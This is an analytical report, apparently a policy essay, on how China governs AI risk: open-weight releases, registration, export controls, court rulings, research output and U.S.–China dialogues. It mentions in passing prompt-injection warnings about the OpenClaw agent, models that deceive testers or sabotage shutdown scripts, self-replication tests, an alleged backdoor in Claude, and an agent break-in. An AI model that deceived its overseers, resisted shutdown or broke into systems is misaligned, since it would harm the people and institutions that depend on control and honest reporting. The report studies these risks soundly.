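Xi Jinping endorsed the practice on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, when he told the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as quoted in The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The government had already made open-source software in general a priority in its 2021 five-year plan, on the grounds that sharing code speeds up scientific and technological progress, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but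 not all*.

One argument for open weights is that a company short of computing power can still win users by publishing its model's weights, since other people then supply the machines. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Researchers across the Chinese industry told two writers for Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, that they lacked the computing power to train and run their models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says that open models also widen the market for Chinese AI chips and carry Chinese technical standards to poorer countries.

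Another argument is that open models can extend China's influence. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for the Sinica Podcast, called the popularity of Chinese open models a once-in-a-generation chance to bring foreigners onto Chinese technology while cheap, open American alternatives are scarce. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) also points to prestige, low training costs and the wish to undercut American laboratories' revenue.

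Moonshot technicians told a writer for The Strategist that their research team favoured open release because of what it allowed them to build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model. If Moonshot keeps a model closed, it may be doing so for revenue, so analysts should be slow to call it a safety decision.

None of these arguments shows that the models are safe to release. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* instead infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials in Beijing did not see their open distribution as an unacceptable risk. This is plausible, particularly for Kimi K3, because by July officials were already meeting AI companies to discuss restrictions. But the inference assumes that officials had assessed the risk. Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, wrote that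 China has no adequate way to assess the risks of open models or track where they spread, although they saw no urgent need to regulate the models available at the time. If they are right, officials may have allowed the releases because nobody was able to advise them against it.

The same officials might decide differently about a later model. The Jamestown Foundation expects a tiered system of governance for open weights. The two Lawfare writers suspected that neither government would be happy once anyone could download a powerful hacking tool, which they thought could be only months away.

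### Filings, campaigns and penalties

According to Lawfare, the CAC had registered 748 generative AI services by the end of 2025, along with 435 applications built on models already registered. Every company that offers such a service to the Chinese public must register it, which takes time and staff for testing. Registration is the most concrete evidence of regulation in this field.

The total of 1,183 includes only successful filings, so it doesn't show how many applicants the CAC turned away, how long companies waited, or what they had to change. Because the tests behind a filing deal mainly with content, the figure mostly measures control of what chatbots tell the public.

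Enforcement campaigns have similar priorities. In April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, whose targets included unregistered services, face-swapping tools, unlabelled synthetic content, rumours and material harmful to children. Some of these are political concerns, and others are fraud and abuse that any government would want to stop. Chinese regulators are not publicly known to have penalised a developer because its model could help to make a biological weapon or resisted its operators' control. The binding rules on AI contain hardly any requirements on these risks, so there may have been no violations to penalise.

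Chinese regulators are sometimes willing to impose burdens on companies, as their rules on AI companions show. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. The rules ban virtual partners for minors and, as AI Safety in China reported, virtual family members too. Companies must provide separate modes for different age groups and get a parent's consent for users under 14. These requirements close off part of the market and force companies to find out how old their users are.

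The agencies loosened the rules for adults. They exempted tutoring bots and office assistants, and they renamed a chapter on "service regulation" to "service promotion and regulation". Child protection explains the measure's strict provisions, and industrial policy explains the lenient ones. The measure is a useful benchmark for the rest of Chinese AI policy because it shows that the CAC can turn a draft into binding rules in less than eight months, even at some commercial cost to companies.

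### The OpenClaw warnings

Chinese authorities mostly issued advice about OpenClaw, the agent program that spread across China early in 2026. The MIIT, through its vulnerability database, warned of "relatively high security risks" in some versions. CNCERT warned about hidden instructions in web pages, malicious plug-ins, known software flaws and the danger that the program would misinterpret what its user wanted. The Ministry of State Security added that OpenClaw could spread misinformation.

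The warnings spread widely. According to AI Safety in China, the ministry's "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times. CNCERT then wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. The AI Industry Alliance began testing the security of the cloud platforms where people run the program.

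None of this was formally binding, and issuing a warning takes an agency little effort. But a state-owned bank would probably think hard before ignoring the Ministry of State Security, so the practical effect may have been larger. Ordinary cybersecurity concerns best explain the episode. Only the point about misread intentions comes close to a concern about loss of control, and CNCERT raised it as a hazard for users rather than for humanity. Still, three separate parts of the state noticed a new kind of AI product and responded within about two months, which is an encouraging sign of how they might handle something worse.

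### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only under licence. Twenty-three concern AI, five biomedicine and 12 solar power. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Ministry of Commerce, 2026) invited comments until 15 November but required companies to register exports of the listed technologies at once. It is unclear whether the ministries have since issued the final list.

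Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the restrictions would apply to models with more than two trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The threshold measures size rather than danger, and a smaller model with better training could be the greater threat. How the draft treats a model also depends on how it leaves the country, as the commerce ministry's spokesperson explained:

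| What goes abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Use of a model through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other companies' software) | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| New open releases of AI technology | Automatic licence, issued almost on request |
| A restricted model installed on servers abroad | Licence required, possibly automatic if the servers are the company's own cloud |
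| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | Restricted |
| AI-driven creation and mutation of malicious code | Banned |

The bottom row is the best evidence that safety played a part. The spokesperson said that such technology could be used against critical infrastructure, that "non-state actors" might obtain it, and that the controls were meant to keep AI under human control. But a strong general-purpose model can write malicious code, and open releases are supposed to get automatic licences. The draft does not settle which rule would apply to the weights of a future model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, and the ministry did not explain. GLM-5.3's own weights were public within a week of the announcement.

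Other parts of the draft have more to do with protecting secrets. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists bans on exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or central government. It presents all the controls as a way to stop core technologies from leaving China. The spokesperson also promised easier terms for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which makes the controls a diplomatic tool too.

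A reader could easily overestimate the announcement's concern with runaway AI. The spokesperson spoke of guarding against technology *shikong*, the usual Chinese term for loss of control. Because the sentence also covered biomedicine and solar power, it presumably meant technology leaving the state's control rather than AI defying its operators. A later passage, on cooperation with other countries over the spread of AI and the risk of losing control of it, is closer to what Western safety researchers mean by loss of control.

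So far the controls seem to have placed little burden on open-weight developers. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The main items on the registration form are the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price; they do not include a safety test. The government will therefore learn a good deal about who receives Chinese AI but little about whether it is dangerous. Except in the case of malware, industrial policy and national security explain the controls better than fear of the technology does.

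### Who pays for the harm

The Supreme People's Court published a 24-article opinion on AI disputes on 7 September 2026 that guides judges at every level. Under the opinion, a company is liable only if it was at fault, unless a law provides otherwise. Judges are to consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, how much harm it might do, and what the developer did or could have done to prevent the harm.

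That last factor gives companies a reason to test their models and keep the results, since a developer with a record of careful testing has a better defence. The court also told judges to take into account that open and closed models differ in how far risks spread and how much control the developer keeps. It did not settle whether these differences count for or against an open-weight developer. A judge might excuse the developer because it cannot control other people's copies, or blame it for having given up control.

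The rule for chatbots is milder. If a model generates a defamatory falsehood, the provider is liable if it fails to act in time after the victim complains. A user who deliberately prompts a model to produce such material is also liable. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) summarises the other main subjects, including cloned faces and voices and algorithms that charge some customers more. People's Court Daily, the court's newspaper, wrote that unnamed members of the court's judicial committee wanted to restrain developers' drive for profit and make them take more responsibility for safety. The drafters left the hardest commercial questions open, including the fair use of training data.

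The opinion will cost some companies money, and it is best understood as a consumer protection measure. When the court launched the opinion, it quoted Xi's July remark about measures to prevent loss of control, but the articles deal with harm to identifiable people who can sue. Damages are a poor deterrent to a catastrophe because they would exceed what any company could pay.

### What never reaches the public record

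The export controls also show how much an analyst can miss by relying on published documents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that Chinese officials had been meeting AI companies to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones. The officials also discussed treating leaks of model technology as a national security offence and restricting the funding of AI start-ups, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). In June the US Commerce Department had blocked foreigners from using some of Anthropic's models, so Beijing may partly have been responding in kind.

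Chinese official sources had published no regulation on this. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* found only reported meetings and one unofficial proposal from a group of legal scholars, whose options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported that month that companies objected. The draft that appeared in October was near the mild end of that range for open models. The commerce ministry confirmed that it had listened to the main companies beforehand but did not disclose what they had said. An analyst who had only the final text would not know that officials had considered anything harsher, or that industry had probably talked them out of it.

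Informal orders leave even fewer traces. In July Schaefer wrote of Beijing's "willingness to slow model releases" but did not name a release that officials had slowed. If the CAC asked a company by telephone to wait a month, the registry would show only a later filing date, and a refusal would not appear at all. This matters for the argument about open weights because officials may have blocked or delayed a dangerous model without outsiders knowing.

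CAICT's published test results have covered less than it planned to test. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. Its first results were for agents on phones and other devices, and many of those agents could not reliably refuse unsafe tasks. CAICT may not yet have run the tests for deception and loss of control, or it may have shared the results only with the companies and the MIIT. Its published results in 2025 were also narrower than its 2024 plan, covering only made-up answers and the security of coding models.

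## What Chinese researchers publish and say

Researchers leave a fuller public record than regulators or companies do, because publishing is part of their job. Outsiders have counted their papers on AI safety, collected their remarks about advanced AI, and questioned Chinese experts and the public in polls, interviews and unofficial meetings. Each method finds people in China who are seriously worried, but with any of them it is much harder to tell how common the worry is.

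### Counting papers

Concordia AI keeps the best-known count of Chinese AI safety papers. For the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, its staff collected papers with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and kept only those about large models or AI models for science. Their subjects included alignment, resistance to attack, tests for dangerous abilities, misuse in chemistry, and deepfakes. Concordia excluded studies of smaller models to keep the dataset clearly defined, though it acknowledged that many of those studies are relevant to safety.

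On this definition, Chinese researchers produced about six "frontier safety" papers a month in mid-2023 and nearly 15 a month over the following half-year. Concordia's July 2026 report counted around 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The rise from nearly 15 to 57 is almost fourfold in two years, but the comparison is rough because the first figure is a six-month average and the second is a single month's count, which may jump around conference deadlines.

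Concordia identified the main research groups by looking at the last two or three names on each paper, which usually belong to the senior people who guided the work. A group qualified if one member was among those names on at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified in 2024, including teams at Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, ByteDance and Microsoft Research Asia. The 2026 report lists 28 groups, 20 of them at universities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten.

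ByteDance's safety papers in the 2024 count came from researchers based in the United States, and Microsoft Research Asia belongs to an American company. An analyst who wants to know what worries engineers at Chinese companies should probably exclude both.

A broader definition of safety gives a much larger number of papers. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts research on making any AI system do its job in the real world with few harmful side effects. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, CSET staff labelled sample articles, and ETO then built a program to apply their judgment to a huge collection of papers. The table shows how the two definitions would classify some typical subjects.

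| | Concordia AI | ETO |
|---|---|---|
| A small vision model that misreads altered road signs | Out | In |
| Bias in a small model that screens job applicants | Out | In |
| A large language model that tries to deceive its testers | In | In |
| Using a large language model to spot deepfakes | In | Probably out |
| Chinese papers per month | Nearly 15 in early 2024 | About 94 on average, 2019–2024 |

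ETO's *AI safety* data page lists 6,772 articles over six years with at least one author at a Chinese organisation, compared with 11,829 for the United States. Chinese output more than quadrupled over the period, while American output grew by 66 percent. The United States also led among the most cited articles, by 1,643 to 916, but Tsinghua produced more of them than any other organisation.

Even two editions of the same count may not be comparable. In ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered 2018 to 2023, American authors contributed to 30 percent of about 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500. The newer edition covers 2019 to 2024. The field was far larger in 2024 than in 2018, yet the American total is lower. ETO probably changed its data or method between editions, so the lower total almost certainly doesn't mean that American safety research shrank.

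Growth in the number of safety papers is also weak evidence of priorities if all AI research is growing. In its first count, for 2017 to 2021, ETO classed 5 percent of American AI papers and 1 percent of Chinese ones as safety research, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. ETO's later counts omit articles published only in Chinese, which are the most likely to be written for a domestic audience.

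The rising number of safety papers shows that safety has become a respectable subject for Chinese computer scientists. A regulator who wanted to test models for deception could find people who know how. But researchers can write about a danger because it is fashionable or publishable, without being worried about it. Concordia's 2024 report features both a Tianjin University test for "power-seeking" and a Shanghai AI Laboratory test that includes Chinese values such as harmony, and only the first has much to do with loss of control.

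Funding is a better sign of institutions' priorities, though the figures are incomplete. In 2024 China's national science foundation invited its first projects on aligning models with human values. One call offered about $400,000 in total, and two of its six research topics concerned safety. EconoTimes also cites Nick Corvino's statement in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Most people who publish on AI safety therefore work for universities, state-backed laboratories or companies, and have an employer to consider when they speak in public.

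### Collecting statements

Quotations are a better guide than papers to what a person believes, if the collector does not choose only the convenient ones. For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), then used the results to find more search terms, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritized officials, senior academics and experts at leading companies. They concluded that experts in both countries had expressed concern about AGI, AI systems that rapidly improve themselves and systems that escape human control.

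Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged such dangers, so they were almost certain to reach that conclusion. They acknowledge this, and add that they did not try to describe the debate over how likely the dangers are. They did establish that some Chinese scientists hold detailed views of this kind. For example, a paper from Peking University's computer science department argues that an "intelligence explosion" would by default end in catastrophe.

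The sample is also small. Three of the seven Chinese quotations on safety and security come from the TC260 document that sets tests for chatbots. Two of those are about forbidden content, and the third is the sentence about deceptive and self-replicating AI that the drafters later dropped.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, used a stricter method. They analyzed 44 government and company documents collected in April 2024, leaving out international declarations because they wanted to see what each country tells its own people. Researchers fluent in both languages read the texts line by line and marked each passage that mentioned a type of risk or a way of governing it. Two authors separately graded the overlap between the countries on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

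The researchers found at least moderate overlap on every category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on some points, including the need to tell users how an AI system works. The study was meant to find topics that diplomats could discuss without quarrelling, and the results are useful for that. They are less useful for comparing how seriously each country takes a risk, since two governments can mention the same danger when only one considers it urgent. The researchers also did not calculate a formal measure of how consistently they had coded the texts. The American half of the evidence is now dated because it relied heavily on President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded.

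The comparison found one difference that bears directly on extreme risks. According to the summary in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), American laboratories defined dangerous abilities and tested for them, while Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice but had not systematically adopted it.

MIRI's memo of July 2026 is the most selective of the three collections. It is meant to show that China wants to coordinate on AI, but it gives no method for choosing its twelve items and includes no contrary statement. Nearly all the items were aimed at foreigners, including speeches at Davos and the United Nations, a meeting with President Biden, open letters from American organisations and a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences appears in four of them. The quotations are real, and some come from the very top of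 the government, but twelve items chosen this way are much weaker evidence than twelve independent statements would be.

A selective reading of open sources could also suggest that there is little concern in China about the risks of advanced AI. A CAICT report covered in Concordia AI's newsletter rated loss of control over AGI a medium-to-low priority. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, has described Chinese AI developers as less interested than Americans in AGI timelines or self-improving AI and more interested in practical products, according to *Chinese AI*, an episode of the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive proposed a coordinated approach to slowing AI development, China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*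 (Lee, 2026).

*The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report in The Straits Times, found that many people in China see warnings of an AI apocalypse as remote and Western. The reporter suggested that if an AI went rogue, Beijing might simply unplug it, cut off the internet and arrest whoever was responsible. Someone who holds that view could support strict regulation and still think loss of control is an American worry.

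Remarks to Party audiences are better evidence than most of MIRI's list, because they were probably not meant to impress foreigners. *The State of AI Safety in China* records several. In late 2023 the computer scientist Gao Wen, who had lectured Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018, wrote articles for newspapers under the Central Party School and the Party's publicity department. He warned that AGI could lead to human extinction. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, raised loss of control in a speech to delegates of China's top political advisory body. Both men chose to raise the subject with people whose opinions matter for their careers, though two examples don't establish a trend.

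### Polls, interviews and unofficial dialogues

Nobody seems to have published a representative survey of Chinese AI researchers' views on loss of control, which would be the most direct evidence. Polls of the public are weak. In March 2024 The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, found that 63 percent of respondents agreed that continued AI development might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of the sample was under 35. The pollsters did not ask people to weigh the danger against the benefits or make clear what "loss of control" meant, so some respondents may have had in mind killer robots and others a flood of fake videos. Concordia, which had reason to welcome the result, warned readers that no poll it had found used a fully representative sample.

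Interviews allow follow-up questions, but the answers depend on whom the interviewer can reach. Singer and colleagues, studying CnAISDA, heard a lot about scientists who fear catastrophe, while Graylin and colleagues found that company laboratories treated safety as a compliance chore. Both accounts are probably accurate for the people they describe.

The best-documented meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Safe AI Forum convenes. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* counts five sessions since October 2023, held at Ditchley Park in England and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. At the Beijing session in March 2024, participants agreed on five "red lines" that no AI system should cross, which concern autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. The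 signatories included Fu Ying, the policy scholar Xue Lan, the leaders of BAAI, the chief executive of Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research, who signed in a personal capacity.

Signing such a statement takes some courage for the head of a company. Two and a half years later, Zhipu still released the weights of GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits. Whether the release crosses the statement's line on cyberattacks is debatable, and the statement didn't designate anyone to decide.

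Joint statements are also negotiated, so a signature may overstate what a person would propose alone. The dialogues, which Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University helped convene, called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and governance. Speaking individually, he and two other prominent Chinese figures, Zhang Hongjiang and Kai-Fu Lee, supported devoting a minimum of between 10 and 20 percent of staff or money to safety. That would still be a large commitment, but solo remarks are better evidence of what a Chinese scientist thinks than group declarations.

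Meetings like these are rare. Concordia counted eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to early 2024, and only two focused on frontier safety. Most participants were diplomats and military specialists, with few scientists or company engineers. One of the more durable results is a glossary of AI terms used in national security, with parallel American and Chinese definitions, first published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. It imposes no commitments, which may explain why it has lasted.

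### Opinion around the May 2026 summit

Chinese specialists published many commentaries around Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, thought a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She wanted the two countries to do narrow technical work instead: comparing safety testing methods, agreeing on terms, rehearsing emergencies and telling each other about AI incidents. She worried that a malfunctioning AI system might look like a deliberate attack.

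Sun Chenghao, from the same centre, wanted Britain, France and Russia to join the existing understanding that humans must control nuclear weapons, and wanted to work out in more detail how to apply it. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured exchanges on testing and incidents if they were reciprocal, but said that China would not submit to reviews whose rules America had written alone. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected think tank, argued that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and that only China and the United States together could lead the world to a workable system of governance.

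The optimism in Concordia's headline partly reflects whose work was in the sample. Two of the four pieces Concordia summarised at length came from a single Tsinghua centre, and all four supported talks of some kind.

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes a more suspicious mood among Chinese participants in unofficial exchanges. The writer has taken part in these exchanges and does not name the participants. Some think America proposes mutual limits when its lead is small and turns to pressure when its lead is large. Others ask why a country with no federal AI law should set the agenda. Many doubt that an American promise would survive the next election or a hostile Congress. Some also worry that a two-power arrangement would damage China's claim to speak for developing countries.

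Their most practical objection is to joint testing. Testing a model thoroughly requires access to its weights, code or training data, and some Chinese experts fear that American testers would use this access to spy on Chinese companies. Testing without this access avoids that risk, but neither side can be sure what the other has hidden. Xiao's proposal avoids part of this problem because two governments can compare how they test for biological misuse without handing over a model, but it would not help them verify a limit on what either side builds.

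By September the mood had worsened. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) listed grievances including American talk of sanctions after Kimi K3 and a Chinese finding of an alleged backdoor in Claude, which led Alibaba to ban Claude internally. Xiao also mildly but publicly criticised her own government for not setting out a clear agenda for the dialogue. Her main suggestion, now even more modest, was that each country name emergency contacts for AI incidents.

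### Do the experts have influence?

Three weeks after that article appeared, Xi and Trump agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the White House announcement that Lee quotes. The timing alone is weak evidence that Xiao's proposal influenced the agreement. She had been making the suggestion since at least May, American experts had made similar ones, and officials on both sides could have thought of a hotline themselves.

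The connection is best documented for CnAISDA, since specialists are known to have lobbied for a safety institute before the government approved one. They got a seat at an international meeting, which officials also wanted, but nothing that would have cost the government money.

Access to officials can also produce no results for years. In March 2024, a group led by Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, published a draft AI law. Staff from the legislature, the CAC and the foreign and science ministries later attended a meeting that discussed it. China still has no such law. Industry has had quicker results. In mid-2023, regulators loosened their rules on generative AI after companies complained about a restrictive first draft.

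Xiao blames the "expertise-authority gap", a phrase Asia Society's analysts had used a few months earlier, so the two diagnoses may not be independent.

### The people foreigners meet

The same few people and organizations keep coming up. Xue signed the Beijing red lines, belongs to CnAISDA, spoke at Concordia's forum and joined Zeng on the panel with Sanders. Concordia is often the host or the guest at such meetings. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that its staff briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco in October 2026. In *Nathan Goes to China*, the host of The Cognitive Revolution podcast describes two weeks among Chinese safety researchers and says he paid his own way, apart from about half a dozen meals. His account is limited by selection rather than by the meals, because a visitor who asks to meet the AI safety community will meet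 people who care about AI safety.

Foreign visitors can get a distorted impression of what Chinese AI experts think, even if everyone they meet is honest, because some experts are more willing to meet them than others. Suppose that 20 of 100 experts are seriously worried about loss of control, and that half of the worried ones and a tenth of the others are willing to meet foreigners. A visitor who met everyone willing would meet ten worried experts and eight unworried ones. More than half of the experts the visitor met would be worried, compared with a fifth of all 100.

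Selection can also leave out worried experts. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet than before, and that some fear trouble with travel or with their institutions if they take part. A worried scientist at a company or a military-linked laboratory might well stay away and say nothing. The true share of worried experts could therefore be higher or lower than a visitor would guess. An anonymous survey in Chinese, sampled from the author lists of major AI conferences, would give a better estimate than another round of meetings.

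## What the evidence says about Chinese views of the risk

Outsiders have to infer what Chinese officials and scientists believe about the dangers of AI from several kinds of imperfect evidence. All of it points to serious concern about political content, except that researchers say little about the subject. Official statements about loss of control are strong, but most of the actions that would back them up are missing.

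The table grades how well each kind of evidence supports the claim that people in the Chinese system take a danger seriously. "Strong" means the evidence is clear and repeated, and "weak" means it is ambiguous, isolated or unfinished. "Absent" means nothing substantial is publicly known, and "contrary" means the evidence suggests a low priority.

| Risk | Official documents | Standards | Institutions | Model tests | Companies and regulators | Researchers |
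|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Cyberattack | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Weak | Absent | Absent | Weak | Absent | Weak |
| Loss of control | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | Contrary | Strong |

Some of these grades are debatable. In October 2026, regulators proposed banning exports of AI-driven malware technology, but the weights of GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits, were public within a week. The grade for conduct on cyberattack is "weak" because of this mixed record. A defender of open weights could fairly object that releasing such models also helps people who protect networks. The Straits Times reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in by OpenAI's agents after more restricted American models proved less useful.

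The one "contrary" grade reflects the steady release, with Xi's encouragement, of powerful models that have had little published testing and that nobody can withdraw once they are out. Some remarks from industry also support that grade. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that Americans were debating. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes him as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. But Thorbecke also cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

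The gaps in the evidence on biological and chemical misuse are the hardest to interpret. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation from May 2026, the host Jordan Schneider points out that people in China can discuss terrorism online only after the authorities have announced arrests. Public silence about terrorists using AI may therefore reflect censorship rather than a lack of concern.

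### Four readings

Analysts who look at this evidence come to at least four different conclusions about what lies behind it.

One view is that Chinese concern about AI risk is **growing and sincere**. Sheehan and Singer, Brian Tse of Concordia AI, and MIRI all come close to this view. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put it most simply when he wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". China Media Project quotes that line to dispute it. Reuters concluded more cautiously that Chinese authorities regard the escape of AI from human oversight as "serious enough to plan for".

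If the concern is sincere, it should appear in documents meant for Chinese readers, become more specific as the technology advances, and eventually turn into duties for companies. The first two have happened. According to Sheehan and Singer, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told Chinese readers that version 2.0 of the Framework had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Version 3.0 went into much more detail about models that deceive their testers.

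The third has barely begun. Two years after the Framework first described an AI that seeks power, companies still do not have to test for dangerous abilities before they release a model. Slow procedure is a poor excuse, because the CAC acted quickly on AI companions. A better defence is that nobody, in China or elsewhere, knows how to write a good test for loss of control. This does not apply to biological misuse, for which tests already exist.

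**Diplomacy.** On this view, Chinese officials talk about AI safety to gain status, influence or concessions. James Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), an American think tank, expected Xi to seek concessions from Trump "at minimal cost" at their September meeting, according to CEPA's *AI Safety – Little Hope for a US-China Deal* (2026). He was describing Xi's aims for the whole summit, not only for AI. Lim (2026) argues in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal role in setting international AI standards. The title of Xi's July keynote fits that argument. It called for a "Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' record of its July 17, 2026 press conference.

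Diplomacy is probably not the only reason Chinese institutions discuss AI safety, since it would lead them to do so mainly in English and before summits. TC260 releases the Framework at a domestic cybersecurity event every September, whether or not a summit is near. Version 2.0 also expands the passages on jobs and warns that AI reduces the value of labour. A party that fears unrest would naturally worry about this, but the warning is of little use in negotiations with Washington.

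A more cynical version, that Beijing talks about safety to get American export controls on chips relaxed, fits poorly with one former US official's account of how the talks came about. Chinese officials certainly want the controls gone, and the Framework complains about them. But if that were why Beijing talks about safety, one would expect it to raise the subject first and ask for concessions in return. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, told ChinaTalk that the Americans pushed for the subject and Beijing gave them "the cold shoulder", partly because it was unhappy about the export controls. China agreed later, once officials saw little downside in talking. Gewirtz also said that Chinese regulators were stopping Chinese laboratories from buying Nvidia chips, for fear of depending on them. A government that blocks such purchases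 may still want the controls lifted, but it seems less desperate for chips than the cynical version implies.

Colville of China Media Project holds that the Party uses "AI safety" to mean, first of all, its own security. Kevin Allison, another CEPA fellow, likewise thinks Beijing's overriding concern is protecting the Party. The filing tests and enforcement campaigns fit this reading very well, as does the September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Thorbecke's column *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (2026) reports that Chen's top concern was damage to social stability from deepfakes and influence operations, followed by cyber threats to sensitive data; Chen did not mention human extinction.

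Some of the technical work is harder to explain by an interest in censorship alone. A state with only that interest would have little reason to let the Shanghai AI Laboratory publish tests of self-replication, or to have standards drafters describe models that sabotage their own shutdown scripts.

One answer is that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. Sheehan and Singer mention this in passing, and Hengesbaugh builds an argument on it in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*. He notes that Chen called for special laws on AI research and development as well as use, and suggests that a Chinese developer whose AI agent broke into a government agency would have good reason to fear the consequences. Current filing rules cover only services offered to the public, so a law covering research could matter a great deal.

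That answer defends the political-control interpretation but makes it harder to test. If a rule against deepfakes and a rule against self-replicating AI both count as political control, almost any rule would. We could distinguish political control from concern about the danger itself in a case where the danger was grave but the Party's authority was not yet at stake, such as a capable model that a laboratory had never offered to the public.

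Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk in May 2026 that Chinese authorities had raised AI safety as an issue but "haven't made up their mind" about it. In September 2025 he had asked people involved in version 2.0 what its new passages meant for policy, and they said roughly that the issue was on the agenda but "we don't know what we think about it". He had also heard conflicting accounts of how officials reacted to Anthropic's Mythos model. Some dismissed it as one more cyber problem, while others seemed shaken.

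If the bureaucracy is undecided, agencies should contradict each other, and proposals should appear and then stall. CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority while TC260 gave it increasing prominence, and the planned guide to guardrails against it has still not appeared. Xi's speech of July 2026 fits this view least well, because an undecided bureaucracy usually stops arguing in public once the top leader has spoken. Sheehan gave his view two months before that speech. But Xi endorsed a goal without saying who should do what, so the agencies still have much to disagree about.

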